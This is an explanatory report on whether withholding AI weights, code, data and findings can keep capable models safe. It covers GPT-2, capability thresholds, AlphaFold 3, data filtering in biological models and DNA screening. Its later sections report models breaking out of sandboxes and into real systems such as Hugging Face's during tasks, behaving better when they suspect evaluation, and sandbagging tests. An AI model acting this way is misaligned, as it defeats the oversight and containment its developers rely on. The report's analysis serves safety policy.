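# Can withholding code, weights and technical knowledge keep highly capable AI models safe?

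## What can be withheld, and what withholding is meant to achieve

AI companies keep part of their work secret. Much of this is ordinary trade secrecy, but since 2019 developers have also given safety as a reason. A capable enough model might help someone run a disinformation campaign, break into computer systems or design a pathogen, and a developer may be able to prevent that by controlling who gets the model or the knowledge needed to build one. Whether this works depends first on what the developer withholds, because different parts of a model let their holder do very different things.

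### The parts of a model

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable hardware and a short program to run them can use the model without paying to train it. They can also train it further on a small set of data, which is called fine-tuning and can add abilities or remove safeguards such as trained refusals.

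Developers can withhold two kinds of code, which differ greatly in value. Sampling code runs a trained model and is of little use without the weights. Training code can produce the weights, but only for someone who also has data and enough computing power.

Training data is the text or other material from which a model learns. For GPT-2, it came from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI found by following links posted and voted up by users of the forum Reddit. A rival with the dataset can skip collecting and cleaning it. A developer can also withhold data from the model itself, for instance by leaving material on dangerous viruses out of the training set.

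Algorithmic insights are techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. The main insight behind GPT-2 can be stated in one sentence: a model trained only to predict the next word, with over ten times its predecessor's parameters (another word for weights) and training data, begins to answer questions and translate without being trained for those tasks. Someone who learns an insight must still train a model, but can do so at lower cost, and people take insights with them when they change jobs.

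The fifth thing a developer can withhold is a finding that a model has produced, such as a flaw in widely used software or, as came up in 2026, a weakness in a cipher. Someone who learns of the flaw can exploit it without any model, so withholding the weights does not help once the finding is out. Conversely, if a developer withholds a finding but sells access to the model, a customer may obtain the same result by asking for it.

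### Degrees of access

A developer that keeps its weights still has to decide who may use the model.

| Degree of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Change, restrict or delete the model |
| Restricted release | Selected outside users | Monitor use, drop a user, withdraw the model |
| Public service | Anyone with an account, on computers the developer controls | Monitor and filter use, ban accounts, shut the service down |
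| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing about copies already downloaded |
| Open weights, code and data | The same people, who can now also repeat the training if they can afford it | Nothing about copies already downloaded |

The first three degrees describe a closed model. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), the most important line is between a public service and open weights. The developer of a closed model can update its filters or revoke access if it discovers a problem. Once people have downloaded open weights, they can copy, modify and share them without the developer's knowledge, and no one can recall them. Anthropic kept its Mythos model well short of open release, offering it only to selected users because of concerns about cyberattack. Where to draw the line for the strongest models was in dispute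 in 2026, and the section on the costs of secrecy discusses this dispute.

Developers can't always control how widely a model is released. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to release the weights later. Someone leaked the weights 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Bostrom on information hazards and openness

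The general problem is older than language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as "a risk that arises from the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that can do harm or help somebody do it. The paper distinguishes several forms. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a competent person can work out alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that was already public but that few had noticed.

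Weights and findings fit the first description fairly well, and algorithmic insights fit the second. This is a problem for a laboratory that announces a new capability and withholds everything else because, as Bostrom observed, merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. He added that clumsy suppression often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. He was listing ways in which information can cause harm, and explicitly left open how common or serious they are.

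Bostrom's 2017 paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, is mainly about competition among AI developers rather than criminals getting hold of a model. By openness, Bostrom mostly meant releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms. He thought this was good on balance in the near term, because useful tools would spread at almost no cost. He saw problems arising later, as developers approach systems that match or exceed human intelligence. If everyone has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate the competitors, and more of them will be close to the lead.

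If the leading team needs six months to build and test a way of controlling its system, it cannot pause that long in a tight race without losing its lead to a less careful one. The more teams there are, the more likely at least one will go ahead without safeguards. The leader would also risk losing its lead if the safe version of its system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Secrecy gives the leader slack to accept such delays, but the argument assumes that it would use that slack for safety.

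Bostrom also discussed arguments for openness. Openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. It also brings in outside critics, who may be especially useful on safety. Developers get less objective feedback about whether a system is safe than about whether it is capable, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. In *Clopen AI*, a response to an early version of the paper, Krakovna (2016) reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many of them feared a concentration of power.

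Bostrom's conclusions, which he called tentative, therefore depended on what was being disclosed. He favoured sharing safety techniques and being open about a project's goals and governance. He thought openness about capabilities would have mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but might speed up the race. Openness about science and code worried him mainly in the final stages, since anything published long before would have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could start open and close later, but a promise of openness that it could revoke would not reassure anyone that the benefits would be shared.

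### GPT-2, the first well-known case

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. It published a technical paper, the sampling code and a much smaller model of 124 million parameters. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing.

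OpenAI did not expect the secret to last, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It also acknowledged that it could not control the ideas, because they were central to AI research generally. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that academic specialists in language processing reacted mostly negatively the day after the announcement. Some of them called the model nothing special and the secrecy a bid for media attention.

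OpenAI then released the model in stages. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, and in the meantime shared the larger versions with selected research partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that OpenAI spaced out the releases to leave time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

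The partners used the time to study GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had chosen the GPT-2 samples. A team at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. In a later Cornell survey that bore directly on the decision to publish, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 and that of the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, so the last increase in size seemed to add little danger.

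By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The company Hugging Face decided against releasing the large model, and the makers of a similar system called Grover initially held back their bigger versions. But later in August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that two master's students at Brown University had made with no previous experience of language modelling.

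The replicators adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the dataset by following Reddit links themselves. They could not find out how OpenAI had filtered its pages, and their attempts to contact OpenAI's researchers failed. Their model still predicted text about as well as the original on most test sets. They put the computing cost at about $50,000, and Google supplied the computing power. Connor Leahy, a student who attempted his own replication that year, had more difficulty. In *Addendum*, he conceded that his model differed from OpenAI's because he lacked details of the method, and that he had made beginner's mistakes in testing it. The missing details made replication harder and less exact, but they did not stop others from reproducing the capability. Withholding the full weights delayed this by about six months.

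When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but admitted it could not know of every threat. This is little help in judging whether the delay prevented any harm. Smaller versions had been public for months without causing visible trouble, which suggests that the model was too weak to be worth misusing on a large scale.

Jack Clark, who had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI, reached much the same view in June 2024 in his newsletter Import AI. He wrote that the misuses OpenAI had listed did occur, but mostly years later, with far better models and interfaces that anybody could use. He suspected that the secrecy had provoked replications by people who wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. That is a guess about what would have happened without the secrecy, though it fits Bostrom's warning about suppression. Clark also roughly estimated that the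 cost of training a GPT-2 had fallen from $50,000 to about $250 in five years, and he doubted that anyone could control a technology that becomes over a hundred times cheaper in that time.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends that outside auditors examine a model during a staged release, and that a neutral board choose who gets early access so that auditors can report unfavourable findings without fear of losing theirs.

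### Five conditions for secrecy to work

GPT-2 was small by later standards, and a frontier model costs vastly more to reproduce. The case still helps separate five claims that people tend to treat as one when they say that keeping a model secret keeps it safe. All five must be true for the argument to hold.

1. **The danger depends on who holds the model.** If the model is too weak to do serious harm in anyone's hands, secrecy protects nobody, as was probably true of GPT-2. Secrecy also falls short if the model is dangerous in its own developer's hands, for example because it can copy itself to other computers.
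2. **The withheld item is what others lack.** A would-be attacker may already have the ideas and be short of laboratory skill or computing power. In that case hiding the ideas achieves little.
3. **The item stays held.** Stable Diffusion's weights failed this condition in 12 days, while GPT-2's stayed with OpenAI and its partners until OpenAI chose to publish. The answer can also depend on the opponent, since a file that is safe from criminals may not be safe from a state.
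4. **Others do not soon get there another way.** They may repeat the work, discover a cheaper method, or train their own model on the outputs of the original. It takes only one of them to publish, however many others hold back.
5. **The time gained is used.** A delay does good if somebody spends it repairing software, building detectors or testing controls. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* puts the time that substantial research on a model's social effects needs at anything from several weeks to years, so a short lead may run out before the work is done.

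The following sections test these conditions, beginning with the levels of capability at which the first one starts to hold.

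## How capability thresholds decide which dangers are live

GPT-2 was probably too weak for secrecy to protect anyone. Developers now try to decide in advance how much ability is dangerous by setting capability thresholds, each of which pairs a level of ability with the protections a company will put in place when its models reach it. Companies use thresholds to decide when to guard weights more closely, restrict what customers do with a model and, in rare cases, stop work on it.

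### From a feared harm to a threshold

A developer starts by naming a harm and saying how bad it must be to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The section on novel weapons in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places this kind of decision at the planning stage, before anyone measures a risk. A company that sets its criteria after seeing the results can choose criteria that its model already meets.

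The developer then works out what a would-be attacker lacks. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic assumes that attackers lack know-how. A model therefore reaches its lower weapons threshold, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon. For new weapons, Anthropic assumes that even a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs would need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it could replace that specialist.

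No company can test this by asking volunteers to build a weapon, so developers use substitutes such as exam questions, laboratory troubleshooting and planning exercises on harmless organisms. A poor result is more informative than a good one, because a model that cannot do an easy part of the job cannot do the whole job, and the developer can rule the danger out. A model that passes may still fail at an untested step, so a pass removes one reason to think the danger is absent but does not prove it is real.

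Developers also need a safety margin, because models improve between rounds of testing and users find better ways to use them after release. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it could not confidently predict ability across such a gap. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, which it thought acceptable while abilities were growing smoothly.

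The last step is protection, and a dangerous model needs two kinds. Security for the weights keeps a thief from running the model with its safeguards removed. Limits on use, such as filters and identity checks, keep a customer from getting the same help through the ordinary service.

### What the frameworks require

Google DeepMind calls its own version the Frontier Safety Framework. All three companies follow the same pattern but have chosen somewhat different dangers.

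| Framework | Thresholds | What triggers security for weights | What triggers limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Both weapons thresholds; automated research | Both weapons thresholds; automated research |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement | "High" in any of the three | "High" in biology and chemistry, or in cyberattack |
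| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, AI research; exploratory levels for misalignment | All except misalignment | The same; for AI research, also large-scale use inside Google |

For each threshold, Anthropic lists the protections it plans to adopt itself and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The industry protections are stricter, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For novel weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt security at about SL4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, where SL1 protects against amateur attackers and SL5 against the most capable states. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which it already applies for known weapons. ASL-3 includes classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and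 answers), checks on trusted users and security controls. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security commitment to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees.

The gap is widest for automated research. Anthropic recommends that no insider, including the chief executive, should be able to use models that can automate research to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, have AI systems search the logs for threats, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly. It makes a firmer promise if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In that case, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Bostrom hoped a leader would use this kind of lead for safety, but the promise does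 not apply when competitors are close behind.

None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattack or self-replication. The company still tests cyber ability, and it withholds the full abilities of its Mythos models from the general public. One of the best-known cases of restricted release is therefore not based on a threshold in this policy.

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyber capability. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes, so safeguards must be in place during development too. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not specified what it would do at the "Critical" level, and that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists self-replication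 only as a research category, which covers dangers that do not yet meet the company's criteria for tracking, so OpenAI studies it but requires no safeguards against it.

Google DeepMind ties its thresholds to RAND's scale. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for those that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. It therefore recommends the strongest protection for models that would give a thief the means to build more models.

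The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies set the exact levels. Signing is voluntary, but a developer can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must write a safety framework, define risk tiers in advance and assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must report their assessment to the EU's AI Office when they put a model on the market. They must also protect unreleased weights, at least against insiders and against outside attackers who do not work for a state. This duty ends if the developer publishes the weights.

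### What models had crossed by November 2026

Anthropic treats its strongest models as past the lower weapons threshold but short of the higher one, CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) placed that model between the two "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reached the same conclusion because Opus 5.5 had not overcome several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

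Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, released in November, by giving expert teams demanding design tasks and asking graders to judge the results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Thirteen of the 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria thought they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overrated small variations on existing work. It saved experts a great deal of time but did not supply a leading specialist's judgement, which is the focus of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict.

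Crossing CB-1 has led to limits on use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. When Fable's filters block a request, an older and weaker model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

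OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that, on preliminary evidence, an upcoming model called Astra might reach "Critical", its highest cyber threshold. It had already paused internal work on Astra on 7 August, and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the work was to stay paused until it met stricter security controls. The threshold led to a pause and tighter security inside the company, but OpenAI had released models under the Astra name by November.

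Anthropic's threshold for automated research has caused the most argument. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling the pace means making two normal years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and two years' progress in one year would be a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

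Anthropic's statements on this threshold changed quickly as it prepared to go public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of its prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on anything it had observed in current models. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

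A day earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 and said the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall pace, but they leave it unclear whether any existing model counts as "highly capable" under the policy. This matters because the policy always requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. It requires review of other reports only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, asks for it.

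The evidence had been close to the threshold for months. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two, and the evaluation organisation METR, which saw the unredacted figures, calculated 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers on both sides leaned towards thinking it had not. A separate METR study put the pace at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that one METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

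Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. If he is right, the redactions slow rivals but also prevent the public from checking whether Anthropic is applying its threshold properly.

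### What secrecy can do about each danger

A capability threshold identifies a dangerous ability, but how much secrecy helps against that ability depends on who must have the model for harm to occur.

| Capability | Who must hold the model for harm to occur | Does secrecy remove the danger or delay it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design | Someone who wants to do harm and has laboratory skill and materials | Delays it until others can get an equally able model | Limits on use, checks on orders for genetic material, detection and treatment of disease |
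| Cyberattack | Any attacker with access; sometimes only the developer, if the model breaks out during a test | Delays attacks by outsiders; does not stop a break-out | Early access for defenders, faster repair of software, secure test environments |
| Self-replication | The developer alone is enough | Neither, if the model can copy itself out; otherwise it delays deliberate release by others | Containment, monitoring, and training that makes the model unlikely to try |
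| Automated AI research | The developer alone is enough | Delays rivals; leaves the developer's own acceleration untouched | Outside review, controls on insiders, agreed limits on pace |

Secrecy is best suited to the dangers of biological design, because a hostile person has to obtain the model and then also do difficult physical work. Cyberattacks need no laboratory, and recent incidents suggest that they may not need a hostile person either. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a task. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The public played no part in either case.

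A model that can replicate itself would most likely start from the developer's own computers, so securing the weights helps only if the model itself can't get past the security. Automated research is dangerous because, as Anthropic explains in its policy, faster progress could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. A laboratory that keeps its methods secret may slow everyone else down while still approaching its own remaining thresholds faster than it can prepare for them.

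### How thresholds fail

Tests can miss a model's ability if the testers don't try hard enough to bring it out. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. An attacker with time and motivation would use those techniques, so a test without them underestimates what the attacker could get the model to do.

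Outside testing also has limits. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks during ten working days of access before release. It said it was not checking compliance with any particular threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication. Such a test is useful evidence about a model's abilities, but it is much less than an independent ruling on whether a company has crossed its own threshold.

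Once models score near the top of a test, it can no longer show that they lack the ability in question. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complained that models had reached the top range of Anthropic's autonomy tests and that he saw no sign of a replacement. He also objected that Anthropic had not explained what result on Mythos 5.2's biology tests would have counted as crossing the CB-2 threshold. Without such a figure, capability may rise in small steps, none of which seems large enough to prompt action.

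A model's ability to recognise a test causes a different problem. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), where most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being evaluated, so some of the fall may reflect good behaviour that appears only in tests.

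A model that knows it is being tested could also spoil a test of ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among its research categories, so it has no settled protection against that either. Business Today's *'Resist shutdown, conceal info'* reports that Anthropic told investors that models' awareness of testing "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

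Finally, companies can change their thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. When Claude Opus 4 became the first model to receive ASL-3 protections in May 2025, that definition was incomplete. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the old system and that its current policy did contain thresholds for ASL-4. Those thresholds lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had originally promised.

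Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, when its models were already past CB-1. The earlier text concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text requires that a model be able to replace a world-leading specialist from start to finish. Anthropic described this as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new threshold is easier to apply, but a model that could substantially help an expert team without being able to replace such a specialist might have met the old threshold and not the new one.

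Some revisions are reasonable, since nobody in 2023 knew what dangerous ability would look like in practice. But companies also revise thresholds in response to competition, which is a harder problem. Anthropic had committed to bringing its own risks down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists what Anthropic still promises regardless of its rivals, chiefly to keep its weapons-related ASL-3 protections and to pursue its published safety goals. OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A single careless release elsewhere could therefore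 weaken the protections around models whose weights are still secret.

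## Biological design: from protein structures to whole genomes

Thresholds and restricted release apply only to models that a company still holds. Many of the most capable models in biology have been public from the start, because the research groups that build them share them like other scientific software. Someone trying to design a dangerous protein may do as well with a free program as with a frontier model. Withholding is still useful in this field, but it is often more useful to withhold a dataset or a finding than the weights of a large language model.

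### Four abilities and the danger in each

Proteins carry out many of the functions of living cells. Each one is a chain of chemical units called amino acids. Their order affects how the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape affects what the protein does. A gene is a stretch of DNA that contains the instructions for building a protein, and a genome is the full set of genetic instructions of an organism or virus.

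A structure predictor, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. This is the least worrying of the four abilities, since the user must already have a sequence. But it lets a designer easily check whether a new protein is likely to fold as intended.

Protein design is the reverse of structure prediction. The user describes a shape or a target, and the model proposes sequences for it. Drug developers want to use this to design antibodies and other treatments. The main danger is a toxin that works like a known one but has such a different sequence that safety checks miss it.

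Genome design could be worse, because a virus can reproduce and spread, while a toxin harms only the people exposed to it. In August 2026 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, reported that the genome models Evo 1 and Evo 2 had designed complete, working genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports 16 successful designs. All were bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and they killed *E. coli*. These results show that a model can design a functioning virus, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could design one that infects people. The makers of Evo 2 deliberately left viruses that infect people out of its training data.

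The last ability is guiding a person through laboratory work, which is a task for general language models such as Claude or ChatGPT. A design is only a computer file until somebody makes the molecule, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that laboratory testing is still needed to find out whether a designed protein works. A model that taught novices to make and test molecules could give that ability to people with bad intentions but no training.

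Large AI companies can partly restrict guidance by restricting their models. They have much less control over the other three abilities, which often sit in small specialised models known as biological design tools. These tools would exist even if Anthropic had never released a language model. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that they learn mainly from biological data, so they are far smaller than frontier language models and easier to train, share and modify. Developers usually publish the weights. In May 2026, for example, the research organisation Biohub (2026) made a new family of protein models freely available and reported that proteins designed with them had bound to five medically important targets in the laboratory.

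The division between small specialised models and large general ones is becoming less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models can design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. They matched or beat specialised models on most of OpenAI's computer tests, but remained weak at predicting a complete protein structure. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets, although specialised models had helped supply sequences and choose candidates.

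A general model may add little for someone who already knows how to run the specialised tools. It helps other users more because it takes instructions in plain language, whereas the specialised tools accept only particular kinds of input and take expertise to combine. General models may also learn to operate these tools for their users, and RAND has begun testing whether they can pick the right tool for a task and run it. Restricting a general model can therefore prevent some unskilled users from producing biological designs, even when its designs are no better than those of a free program, at least until an equally helpful general model has open weights.

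### AlphaFold 3: six months of secrecy

Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in the journal *Nature* in May 2024. It had published the code of the previous version, but it withheld both the code and the weights of AlphaFold 3. Scientists could use the model through a website, but only for non-commercial work and with limits on the molecules they could study. They also received pseudocode, which outlines the algorithms but can't be run on a computer. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that the letter's organisers complained it would take months to turn the pseudocode into a working program of similar quality.

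Safety was at most part of the reason for the restriction. *Nature* told Retraction Watch that it considers biosecurity, among other things, when deciding what code authors must share. DeepMind said it was balancing researchers' access against commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. An Undark opinion piece questioned whether biosecurity explained the restriction, and found only a general statement that DeepMind had consulted 50 experts about capabilities and risks. The case therefore shows little about DeepMind's safety policy, though it is still good evidence of how long such a secret lasts.

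The Chinese company Baidu released a similar model, HelixFold3, in August 2024, about three months after the *Nature* paper. By October a start-up had published the weights of another, Chai-1. Boltz-1, from a team at MIT led by two graduate students, followed in November. MIT (2024) described it as the first fully open-source model to perform at AlphaFold 3's level. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code that same month but gave the weights only to academics who applied for them, and by then anyone refused access could download a comparable model.

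Part of the explanation is that DeepMind had published the ideas. Competitors lacked only a working program and a trained model, which they could produce with some months of engineering and enough computing power. They also had strong reasons to do it. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that, years earlier, drug companies had paid for much of the computing behind OpenFold, an open project to replicate AlphaFold. They did so because they did not want to depend on Google. A model useful only to criminals would probably attract fewer and poorer imitators. Biological design tools are valuable to medicine, so the people who reproduce them are mostly respectable scientists who publish the results for everyone.

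The delay was about as long as GPT-2's, and nobody seems to have planned to build a defence in that time.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

The makers of ESM3, a protein model, published the weights of a version trained without a large set of viral proteins. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals and plants. Both groups hoped this would make their models poor at dangerous tasks but leave them good at everything else.

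Filtering the training data works as long as nobody tampers with the model. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) compared models of the same design trained with and without viral proteins. Removing the viral data made the models worse on viral proteins, especially the larger models, and left them almost unchanged on other proteins. In one test, models predicted the effects of mutations. Between the smallest and largest model sizes, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, most of the loss came from one family of viruses, and filtering made hardly any difference for some others.

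The protection was also cheap to undo. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of data that had been filtered out, the models recovered almost all the lost performance. Recovery cost more for larger models, but only about $80 in computing time even for the largest. An attacker would also need suitable data and enough skill to train the model.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of Evo 2, had more mixed results. Training on some viruses quickly restored the model's performance on their close relatives, but it helped much less with more distant groups, and in one case hardly at all. Some of the model's ability seemed to have survived the filtering, since the researchers could use its internal activity to make useful predictions about viruses without retraining it.

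Retraining can restore an ability without making a model dangerous. After retraining, Evo 2's predictions about mutations had an average correlation of only 0.164 with laboratory measurements, where 1 would be a perfect match. An older model that had never been filtered scored about the same, so the filter had not removed a very powerful ability. Wei and colleagues concluded that the model was still too limited to be readily useful for harm. Retraining would restore more ability in a better model filtered in the same way.

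Filtering of this kind probably stops casual misuse, but a determined group with the right data can reverse it. It may be harder to reverse in language models, since *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models withstood more retraining than earlier studies had tried. For both kinds of model, the safeguard depends on whether an attacker can find the data the developer left out.

### A finding kept back until there was a fix

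Companies that make DNA to order are an important checkpoint, because most researchers buy the DNA for a new protein instead of making it themselves. Many of these companies run screening software that compares each order with known toxins and pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI could redesign a toxin so that the software would no longer detect it.

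Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used openly available design models to generate thousands of variants of the toxin ricin. They changed the protein's sequence while trying to preserve its structure, as one might paraphrase a sentence. When they submitted variants to DNA companies' screening systems, nearly all passed, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The researchers did not make the toxins, so they did not know how many would have worked.

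That October, Horvitz showed the result to the official in charge of biosecurity at the US National Security Council, who advised him not to circulate it. The researchers worked discreetly with DNA companies and makers of screening software on a fix for ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. They then sent the fix to DNA companies around the world.

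In the wider study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested several screening tools on many redesigned proteins. Before the repair, some tools could not detect these proteins reliably. Afterwards, the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs that were more likely to work according to computer estimates.

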